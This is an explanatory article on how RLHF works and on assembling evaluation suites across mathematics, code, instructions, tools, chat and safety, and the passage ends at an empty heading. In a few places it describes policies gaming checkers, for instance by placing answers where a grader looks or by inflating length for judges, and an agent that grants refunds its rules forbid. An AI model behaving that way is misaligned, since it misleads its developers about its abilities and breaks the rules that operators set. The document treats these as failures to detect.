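# Benchmarks for evaluating reinforcement learning from human feedback across task types

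## How RLHF works and what summary and chat tests leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Developers turned to it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as explaining an idea clearly or replying with tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method from a 2017 experiment, in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games, through text summarisation to ChatGPT. OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT in 2022 that it had trained the model with RLHF. Researchers long judged the results of RLHF mainly on summaries and chat answers.

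### From a base model to a trained policy

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar.

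In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. OpenAI used only about 10,000 examples for this stage of training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard.

Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person marks which is better. From many such judgements the developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

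$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the person chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected and $r$ the score. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts.

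The last stage optimises the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the better ones. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \Big]$$

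The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes to prompts from the set $D$. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The divergence equals the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty partly to preserve the abilities the model already has. They also include it because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy optimized too strongly against it produces answers that score well but aren't good.

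The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores a point higher, the best policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 22,000 times as likely to do so, and the reference model hardly matters.

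### Four algorithms and two kinds of reward

Nobody can compute that solution directly because it requires summing over every possible answer. Four algorithms for approximating it recur in research on RLHF and asynchronous training.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward that an answer will earn. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that lead to less. It stops raising or lowering a token's probability further once the token's importance ratio (its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it) leaves a narrow band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

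Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ stands in for the reward. Training aims to widen the gap in this quantity between the chosen and rejected answers.

Online DPO keeps this loss but replaces the stored pairs with new ones. The current policy generates two answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranked pair.

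Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the two score about +1.7 each and the six about −0.6 each. If all eight earn the same reward, they all score 0, and that prompt adds no reward signal to the policy's training.

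A reward can be learned, meaning a reward model produces it, or verifiable, meaning it comes from an automatic check. Lambert gives two examples of verifiable rewards. In one, a program extracts the final answer to a question about the sum of the primes below 20 and compares it with 77. In the other, a Fibonacci function has to pass a few unit tests. A pass usually earns 1 and a failure 0. No such program can grade an explanation of opportunity cost, so that task still requires a reward model.

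PPO, Online DPO and GRPO work with either a learned reward or one computed by a rule, so readers can't infer the kind of reward from the algorithm's name. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Online DPO both to train a chatbot with a reward model and to train on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. Evidence from one kind of reward may not carry over to the other, because a learned reward is an estimate and its errors can change as the policy's answers change.

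### Who wrote the answers, and when

Training is on-policy when the policy learns from answers that its current version wrote, and off-policy when an older version or another model wrote them. Offline training is the extreme case, where the dataset of answers is fixed from the start, as in ordinary DPO. Online training keeps producing new answers, which may be on-policy or slightly out of date.

How out of date depends on the schedule. In a synchronous run, writing and learning take turns. Version 1 of the policy writes a batch of answers while training waits, then training turns version 1 into version 2 while generation waits, and so on. An asynchronous run does both jobs at once on separate graphics processors (GPUs). The simplest schedule, which Noukhovitch and colleagues used, goes like this:

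| Round | GPUs that generate | GPUs that train | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 writes batch A | Idle | – |
| 2 | Version 1 writes batch B | Batch A turns version 1 into version 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Version 2 writes batch C | Batch B turns version 2 into version 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Version 3 writes batch D | Batch C turns version 3 into version 4 | 1 |

From the third round on, version *t* generates answers while version *t*+1 is in training. Policy lag, or staleness, is the number of updates between the version that generated an answer and the version that learns from it, and here it settles at one.

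Asynchronous training saves time because the two groups of GPUs work in parallel. If writing a batch takes 60 seconds and learning from it takes another 60, a synchronous run needs 120 seconds per update and an asynchronous run needs 60. The saving is smaller when one job takes longer than the other. If writing takes 90 seconds and learning takes 30, the asynchronous run needs 90 seconds per update, and the training GPUs sit idle for 60 of them.

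Real answers also vary in length. Lambert notes that reasoning models can write from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and in a synchronous run one slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise describes asynchronous training as most useful when generation is much slower than training or a few answers run very long. Asynchronous training takes more memory, since the generating GPUs need a stable copy of the policy while training updates another.

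Using separate GPUs also increases speed because each job can run on software built for it. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that vLLM, a program for generating text, was 12 times as fast as a common training library at writing short answers with a 7-billion-parameter model. A synchronous run can also use vLLM if its operators accept that some GPUs will sit idle, so this part of the speed-up doesn't come from asynchrony itself.

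In larger systems the lag is less regular than in the table. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while an answer is being written from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits in a pool. Long answers build up more lag during writing, so discarding the stalest answers may remove a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

Learning can also be off-policy in a synchronous run. If the run generates one large batch of responses and then makes many updates from it, only the first update is on-policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied how off-policy the learning was by making between 1 and 64 updates per round of generation. According to Lambert, even a run that looks perfectly synchronous is slightly off-policy in practice, because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities from the same model.

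### The summary test and the chat test

The older of the two traditional tests uses TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. A companion dataset records which of two summaries people preferred. The policy learns to summarise posts, and its score is its win rate, the share of posts for which a judge prefers its summary to the human one.

The judge can be a model instead of a person. In their experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters. The gold model relabelled the pairs of summaries, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the smaller model. The gold model then scored the result. This is a sensible laboratory design because it gives the researchers a fixed standard, so they can see when a policy scores higher on the smaller model without scoring higher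 on the gold model. But the gold model is itself a learned reward model, and the training signal derives from its labels.

Chat tests follow the same pattern with broader prompts. The policy answers general requests, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) compares each answer with a reference. AlpacaEval is a well-known automatic test of this kind, while Arena asks human users to choose between two anonymous models. For their chatbot, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on No Robots, a set of 10,000 human-written answers. They sampled three more answers to each prompt, making four with the human one, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the better answer in each of the six possible pairs. They then trained a reward model on those picks. Finally, GPT-4o judged the trained chatbot's answers against human ones on held-back prompts.

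The win rate rose from 31.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 57.2% after Online DPO. The average answer also grew, from 198 tokens to 286 in the synchronous run and 291 in the asynchronous one.

### What a higher win rate leaves open

A win rate alone can't show how much of that gain comes from quality and how much from length. Some of the extra text may well have helped, since Lambert reports that average users often like longer, more complete answers. He cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer while it climbed ten places on Arena's human-judged ranking. Length became a common enough problem that AlpacaEval and another chat test, WildBench, now include a statistical correction for it.

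Judges have other biases besides length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, lists the order in which judges see two answers, the answers' presentation, and their resemblance to the judge's own style. The size of each bias depends on the judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all of them except Skywork.

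*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) used a large collection of existing tests to check whether the preferences of judge models track more concrete measures. It found no correlation with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and found that judges put style ahead of both factual accuracy and safety. Judge models have changed since 2024, so the finding may overstate the problem in current ones. Still, anyone who uses a chat win rate as a stand-in for honesty or safety has to show that the particular judge's preferences track those qualities.

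Even an unbiased judge could only grade what the prompts call for. Summarising a Reddit post seldom takes arithmetic and usually involves nothing to refuse, so a policy could get much worse at multi-step calculation, or start helping with dangerous requests, and keep its TL;DR score. General chat covers a wider range of tasks, but a prompt set with few harmful requests barely tests refusals, and a judge that does not check facts will miss false claims that are fluently written.

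The test scores are also closely tied to the training reward. GPT-4o supplied the preferences behind the chatbot's reward and judged the final evaluation, and the gold model filled both roles for TL;DR. A higher win rate in this set-up is good evidence that the optimisation worked, which is useful when comparing two training schedules, but it is poor evidence about any ability the reward did not measure.

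Lambert recounts that developers using DPO or PPO to raise chat scores have at times seriously damaged a model's mathematics or coding. Alibaba's team reported that DPO improved human preference ratings for its early Qwen models but lowered their benchmark results. AlpacaEval results published in April 2024 showed a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Direct Nash Optimization outscoring versions of GPT-4, a much larger system. In Lambert's view, no model of that size could then match GPT-4 across a comprehensive set of tests.

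Preference training can raise chat scores without weakening other skills. The preference stage of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, raised chat scores and improved other skills as well, but its developers could know that only because they had measured those skills. When the institute chose the final version of a later model, Olmo 3, it passed over the candidates with the highest judge-scored chat results for one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

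## Assembling a suite that covers several task types

The Allen Institute for AI ran the same suite, a fixed collection of tests, on every candidate model, so it could weigh Olmo 3's chat scores against its mathematics and coding scores. To build a suite, developers list the behaviours that training could improve or damage, choose at least one test for each, fix the prompts and decoding settings (the rules for sampling an answer), set some tests aside until the end, and remove test questions from the training data. An early reason to build such suites came in 2022, when OpenAI found that RLHF had made a model more popular with its judges but worse at several older tasks.

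### The alignment tax

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT, which was trained with a learned reward, with its base model, GPT-3. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But ordinary PPO training lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax".

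The remedy, which OpenAI named PPO-ptx, adds a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, which rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well as it learns to give answers that people like. PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, but it cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD. A likely reason is that the penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, which included little resembling the damaged tasks.

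Mixing in pretraining text hardly changed the labellers' preferences, so a preference test alone would have missed both the damage and the repair.

Public language tasks aren't enough on their own either, so a suite also needs tests of open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two large compilations of public tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. Contractors who sorted customers' prompts found that about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for the classification and question answering that are more common in public datasets.

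### Listing behaviours and choosing tests

A good suite tests for both behaviours that the reward reinforced too strongly and behaviours that training barely touched. InstructGPT made mistakes of both kinds. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because labellers were instructed to reward epistemic humility. InstructGPT also went along with a question about why it's important to eat socks after meditating, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise.

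The suite in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is a sensible starting point. It tests knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. The Olmo 3 suite keeps these categories and adds a test of function calls, in which the model has to use outside tools.

A more recent suite sorts its tests by how close they are to the training data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning and no reward. They divided the tests into four groups: mathematics, reasoning outside mathematics (code, science, broad knowledge), general capabilities such as instruction following and truthfulness, and safety. With different training data, the groups would change. Training on code instead of mathematics raised the score on LiveCodeBench,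 a coding test, from 55.1% to 66.9%, and lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 66.0% to 60.3%.

Grouping benchmarks by how close they are to the training task is better than listing them by subject because developers must state, before the run, where they expect gains and where they are looking for side effects. In reinforcement learning, closeness depends on the reward as well as the prompts. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, is closer to the training task for a policy trained on similar checks than for one trained on a reward model of chat preferences.

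Ren and colleagues also give a reason to test the model during training as well as at the end. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but fallen below its starting point on IFEval. After eight passes, its IFEval score was 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training. Reinforcement learning may not follow the same curve, but a single early measurement could mislead there too.

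Each test also needs to leave room for scores to rise. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both before and after reinforcement learning, so that test could hardly have shown an improvement. For its suite, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) dropped tests that were noisy or that models had nearly mastered, and added harder ones such as AIME.

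### Fixing prompts and decoding

Two teams can run the same benchmark and measure different things if they prompt the model differently. Lambert and colleagues tried two prompts on DeepMind Mathematics, which contains 56 categories of problem. The first showed the model worked examples, as is usual for base models. The second asked for step-by-step reasoning and described the answer format. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2 with the first prompt and 54.7 with the second, while the score of a model that combined Llama 3.1 with the older Tülu 2 recipe fell from 21.7 to 13.6. Changing the prompt widened the gap between the two models from 0.5 points to 41.1.

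The rule for finding the final answer in a response also affects scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, models often ignored the requested format, so Tülu 3 searched for the answer in three ways, which sometimes raised a score by as much as 10 points. A strict rule is risky when the reward is an automatic check, because the policy may learn only to put its answer where the checker looks, and its test score will then rise without any improvement in mathematics.

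Olmo 3 fixed the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, at 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. It allowed 32,768 tokens and removed the model's thinking before scoring the answer. It also fixed the version of vLLM to avoid differences between releases. Tülu 3 mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and allowed 4,096 tokens. The length limit needs particular care when training makes answers longer, because a truncated answer usually counts as wrong.

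Papers differ even in how they score IFEval. Tülu 3 reports the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, under a lenient reading of the answer. Ren and colleagues report the share of individual instructions the model met, under a strict reading. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

Sampling makes scores vary from run to run, so Ettinger and colleagues took 32 answers to each AIME problem and 10 to each coding problem. They ran each of 14 models three times and found an average standard deviation of about 0.2 points on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and 1.5 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Testing took 10–20% of their computing budget while they developed the 7-billion-parameter recipe. A team with less computing power could run a small subset during training and the whole suite at the start and end.

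### Setting some tests aside

Developers who use a test's scores to make decisions gradually fit those decisions to the test. During Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, the team tested its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. This procedure is reasonable, but it favours checkpoints that scored well on those two tests by chance.

The team guarded against this by splitting its suite into development tests, which guided its decisions, and a smaller set of held-out tests, whose scores nobody looked at until the models were finished. The held-out tests covered the same skills except safety. The team paired MATH with DeepMind Mathematics, and HumanEval, a Python coding test, with BigCodeBench. IFEval covers 25 kinds of constraint, so Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD to test 52 others.

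The pairs revealed some overfitting. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data included synthetic instructions based on the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, the development test. When the team left out the group of datasets containing these instructions, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on its partner, IFEval-OOD, barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0.

In mathematics, Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to formatting. From fine-tuning to the final 8-billion-parameter model, the score on MATH rose from 31.5 to 43.7, while the score on DeepMind Mathematics rose only from 32.3 to 35.4. The steps in between were DPO on synthetic preference pairs and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. MATH often requires LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations. The trained models also used LaTeX on DeepMind's problems, where it disrupted their reasoning and interfered with the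 program that extracted their answers.

The team's conclusion that its pipeline generalised well holds on average, but not for coding in the smaller model. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 12.2% to 21.6%, while the smaller one fell from 11.5% to 7.4%, which means it solved 11 of the 148 problems instead of 17.

The lack of a held-out safety test was a serious gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5 over the same stages while its overall average rose from 60.6 to 65.1. The developers could see the drop, but they had no unseen prompts to test how well the remaining refusals generalized.

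A held-out test also has to differ from the test used during development. The Olmo 3 team used RULER to guide its work on long documents and held back HELMET, but part of HELMET reimplements RULER's tasks and so gives little independent evidence. A test also does not stay held out forever. GPQA was unseen during Tülu 3's development, and a year later Olmo 3's developers were using it to choose training data.

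Developers who test on their own users' prompts can split the prompts by user. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

### Removing test questions from the training data

Hiding a score doesn't help if the policy was trained on the test questions. Tülu 3 found overlaps between popular public training sets and its own tests, and removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset because it overlapped with MATH.

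Olmo 3's developers dropped a training example if it contained at least half of the 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) in a test question. They applied this rule to the data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

A 20-word question contains 13 8-grams. The developers would remove a training example that copies the first 15 words, because it shares eight of those 8-grams (62%), but keep one that copies the first 12 words and shares five (38%). To avoid false alarms, they ignored stock phrases and, in mathematics, matches consisting mostly of single symbols.

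The way overlap is counted can determine whether a near-copy is removed. Suppose a training example copies a 20-word question but changes the tenth word. The change breaks eight of the question's 13 8-grams, leaving 38% matching, so the filter keeps the example. The original Tülu 3 rule instead counts the share of the question's tokens that lie inside some matching 8-gram. If each word is one token, 19 of the 20 still do, so this rule removes the example. Ettinger and colleagues describe the first method but used Tülu 3's toolkit, so their filter may have applied the stricter rule. In a 60-word question the choice hardly matters, because one changed word breaks at most eight of 53 8-grams.

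Neither version can catch a thorough paraphrase. Tülu 3 tried comparing questions by meaning, using embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), but found it hard to tell a reworded question from a different question on a similar subject.

Test questions may also appear in the base model's pretraining data, which cleaning the later training data doesn't fix. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a base model has seen the test questions, training with spurious rewards can raise its score as much as training with correct ones. They therefore also removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning prompts and the earlier training data for their experiments on reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Anyone who starts from a model with undisclosed training data can't check for these overlaps, and should include some tests written after the model's release.

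### What an average hides

Results for Olmo 3 Think 7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, show why a suite needs more than one headline number. Its developers published scores after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The reward in the last stage combined automatic checks with scores from a judge model for tasks such as chat. Generation and training also ran asynchronously, so the results reflect the whole training recipe and can't isolate the effect of policy lag. Each single-test score is the mean of three runs.

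| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| AGIEval English (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
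| MBPP+ (code) | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| **Average of the 16** | **61.9** | **64.1** | **66.9** |

The average rises by two or three points at each stage, but the scores on IFEval, AIME 2024 and GPQA do not all rise with it. DPO lowered the IFEval score by 2.0 points and raised AIME 2024 by 5.0 and GPQA by 2.8. Reinforcement learning then reversed the direction of all three, raising IFEval by 12.3 points and lowering AIME 2024 by 3.0 and GPQA by 2.4. The average of these three tests still rises from 64.4 to 66.4 after DPO, and then to 68.7 after reinforcement learning because the gain on IFEval is larger than the two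 losses combined.

The same thing happens across the whole table, where four of the 16 scores fell during reinforcement learning and the two instruction tests account for more than half of the total rise. An equal average also weights each skill by how many tests the developers happened to include for it, so mathematics, with four tests, counts four times as much here as chat, with one.

A lower score in the table doesn't always mean the model lost a skill. The AIME 2025 score rose by 1.9 points while the AIME 2024 score fell by 3.0, so it would be rash to conclude that reinforcement learning made the model worse at competition mathematics. GPQA was also the noisiest test in the suite. A fall in one score is a reason to check related tests and repeat the measurement.

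Longer training can produce the same tradeoff. When the developers extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter version from 750 steps to 2,300, IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1, but AlpacaEval 2 fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Whether the longer training is worthwhile depends on what the model is for, which an average score doesn't take into account.

### A usable suite

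The suite below follows the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 designs and pairs each test of mathematics, code, instruction following and safety with a held-out test of the same skill. These pairs also give an early warning of reward gaming, since a policy that exploits one checker should gain more on the test resembling that checker than on the other test in the pair. DROP is included to check for the alignment tax, which still occurs. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model lost three points on DROP during DPO while its overall average rose by 3.6. Developers should report each row separately and decide before training how large a loss they would accept.

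| Task type | Test | Scoring method | Number of items | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Matching final answer, averaged over 32 attempts | 60 problems | Weaker multi-step calculation |
| Mathematics, held out | DeepMind Mathematics | Matching or algebraically equivalent answer | 56 categories of problem | Gains tied to one answer format |
| Code | HumanEval+ | Unit tests | 164 problems | Programs that no longer work |
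| Code, held out | BigCodeBench-Hard | Unit tests | 148 problems | Gains limited to short, familiar exercises |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | Program checks each constraint | 541 prompts | Ignored limits on length, format or wording |
| Precise instructions, held out | IFEval-OOD | Program checks each constraint | 52 constraints, each with several prompts | Skill limited to the constraints used in training |
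| Science knowledge | GPQA-Diamond | Matching multiple-choice answer | 198 questions | Lost knowledge or scientific reasoning |
| Reading | DROP | Word overlap with the correct answer | About 9,500 questions | An alignment tax on older skills |
| Tool use | Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | Program checks the function calls | Depends on the version | Wrong tool or wrong inputs |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | Judge model's win rate, corrected for length | 805 prompts | Less helpful open-ended answers |
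| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 817 questions | Repetition of common misconceptions |
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, Tülu 3's subset | Classifier labels refusals | 321 prompts | Help with harmful tasks |
| Needless refusal | XSTest | Classifier labels refusals | 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts | Over-refusal |
| Safety, held out | WildJailbreak test set | Classifier labels refusals | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts | Refusals that fail against disguised requests |

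## Tests with answers that can be checked

A program can compare a number with an answer key, run code or count the commas in a reply, and it doesn't favour long or polished answers. Program-graded tests are therefore a good check on a policy trained with a learned reward, since the reward model plays no part in the grading. They are a less independent check on a policy trained with verifiable rewards, because the reward came from a similar program with similar mistakes. Most research into how these tests fail has used verifiable rewards.

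| Test | Sample item, in paraphrase | Number of items | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. How many does each person get? (6) | 1,319 | The final number matches |
| MATH-500 | For how many whole numbers *n* above 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power? (7) | 500 | The final expression equals the key |
| AIME 2025 | Add up all the number bases above 9 in which "17" divides "97". (70) | 30 | The final whole number matches |
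| HMMT February 2025 | Add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. (103) | 30 | The final expression equals the key |
| BeyondAIME | New problems at least as hard as the last questions of an AIME paper | 100 | The final whole number matches |
| HumanEval+ | Write a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list lie closer together than a given distance | 164 | The code passes every unit test |
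| LiveCodeBench | Cards marked a, b and c lie in a row. Can one swap at most put them in order? | 279 in one version-5 selection | The code passes every unit test |
| IFEval | Summarise a web page in at least 300 words, without commas, and highlight three section titles | 541 | A program confirms each constraint |
| IFBench | Answer a question using a set number of different conjunctions | 58 kinds of constraint | A program confirms each constraint |
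| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) | Use the supplied function to find the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5 | Depends on the version | The function's name and inputs match |
| τ²-bench | Change a customer's flight without breaking the airline's rules | 278 tasks | The booking records end in the right state |

### Mathematics

Errors in a long calculation compound. A policy that gets each step right 98% of the time solves an eight-step problem correctly 85% of the time, but only 66% of the time if its accuracy per step falls to 95%. A mathematics test can therefore expose a small loss of accuracy that a judge reading a fluent explanation would miss.

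GSM8K is the easiest of the five. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of school math problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student could solve. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. Many papers use this same sample, including *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024).

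*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so exact matching is enough. Answers in HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, can also be fractions or roots, so the grading program has to recognise when two different expressions are equal. If it can't read one correct answer on a 30-problem test, the model's score drops by 3.3 percentage points.

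*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses a careful version of this process. It asks the model to put its answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. A parser then converts the answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the key. A judge model also compares the answer with the key. When the parser and the judge disagree, a person reads the response and corrects the parser if necessary.

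### Code, instructions and tools

Preference training can teach a policy to write code that looks tidy and well explained but fails on an empty list or a negative number. Unit tests catch this only if they include such cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that HumanEval+ runs about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval on the same problems, and that the extra tests lower scores by as much as 19% to 29%. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records their dates, so developers can limit testing to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

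If a reward model favours long answers, the policy may start to overrun word limits, a side effect that IFEval and IFBench are good at detecting. IFBench, like IFEval-OOD, uses constraints that IFEval doesn't. In both IFEval and IFBench, the program checks only the constraint, so a useless reply with no commas still passes a no-commas rule.

BFCL tests tool use by checking whether the model chose the right function and gave it the right inputs. Some items offer no suitable function, which exposes a model that calls a tool whenever one is available. τ²-bench tests longer conversations. The model acts as a customer-service agent, a second language model plays the customer, and a program checks the records at the end. A model that has learned to please people may grant a refund that the company's rules forbid, and a judge of chat answers might even prefer that reply.

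Scores on tasks with tools can also reflect what the model already knows. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running models with and without tools. On LitQA2, a set of questions about scientific papers, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 24.4 without tools and 38.2 with them, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 36.0 without tools and 29.8 with them. Testing only with tools would have shown the 8.4-point gap between the models, but not that tools raised Olmo's score by 13.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 6.2.

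### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is accuracy with one answer per problem. Mean@k, which some papers call avg@k, is the average accuracy over *k* sampled answers per problem, and it estimates pass@1 with less noise. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* answers is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a policy perfect at problem A but unable to solve problem B:

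| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 82.5% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Before training, ten attempts almost always include a correct answer to problem A, and they include one to problem B 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Training raises pass@1 by 20 percentage points but lowers pass@10 by 32.5 points.

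In practice nobody knows the true success rates. Researchers sample *n* answers to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer among ten, pass@5 is 0.5.

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question cares about pass@1. Pass@k matters when a checker can pick out the right answer from several. It also matters for further training, because the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group with no correct answer, as is now the case with problem B.

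### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

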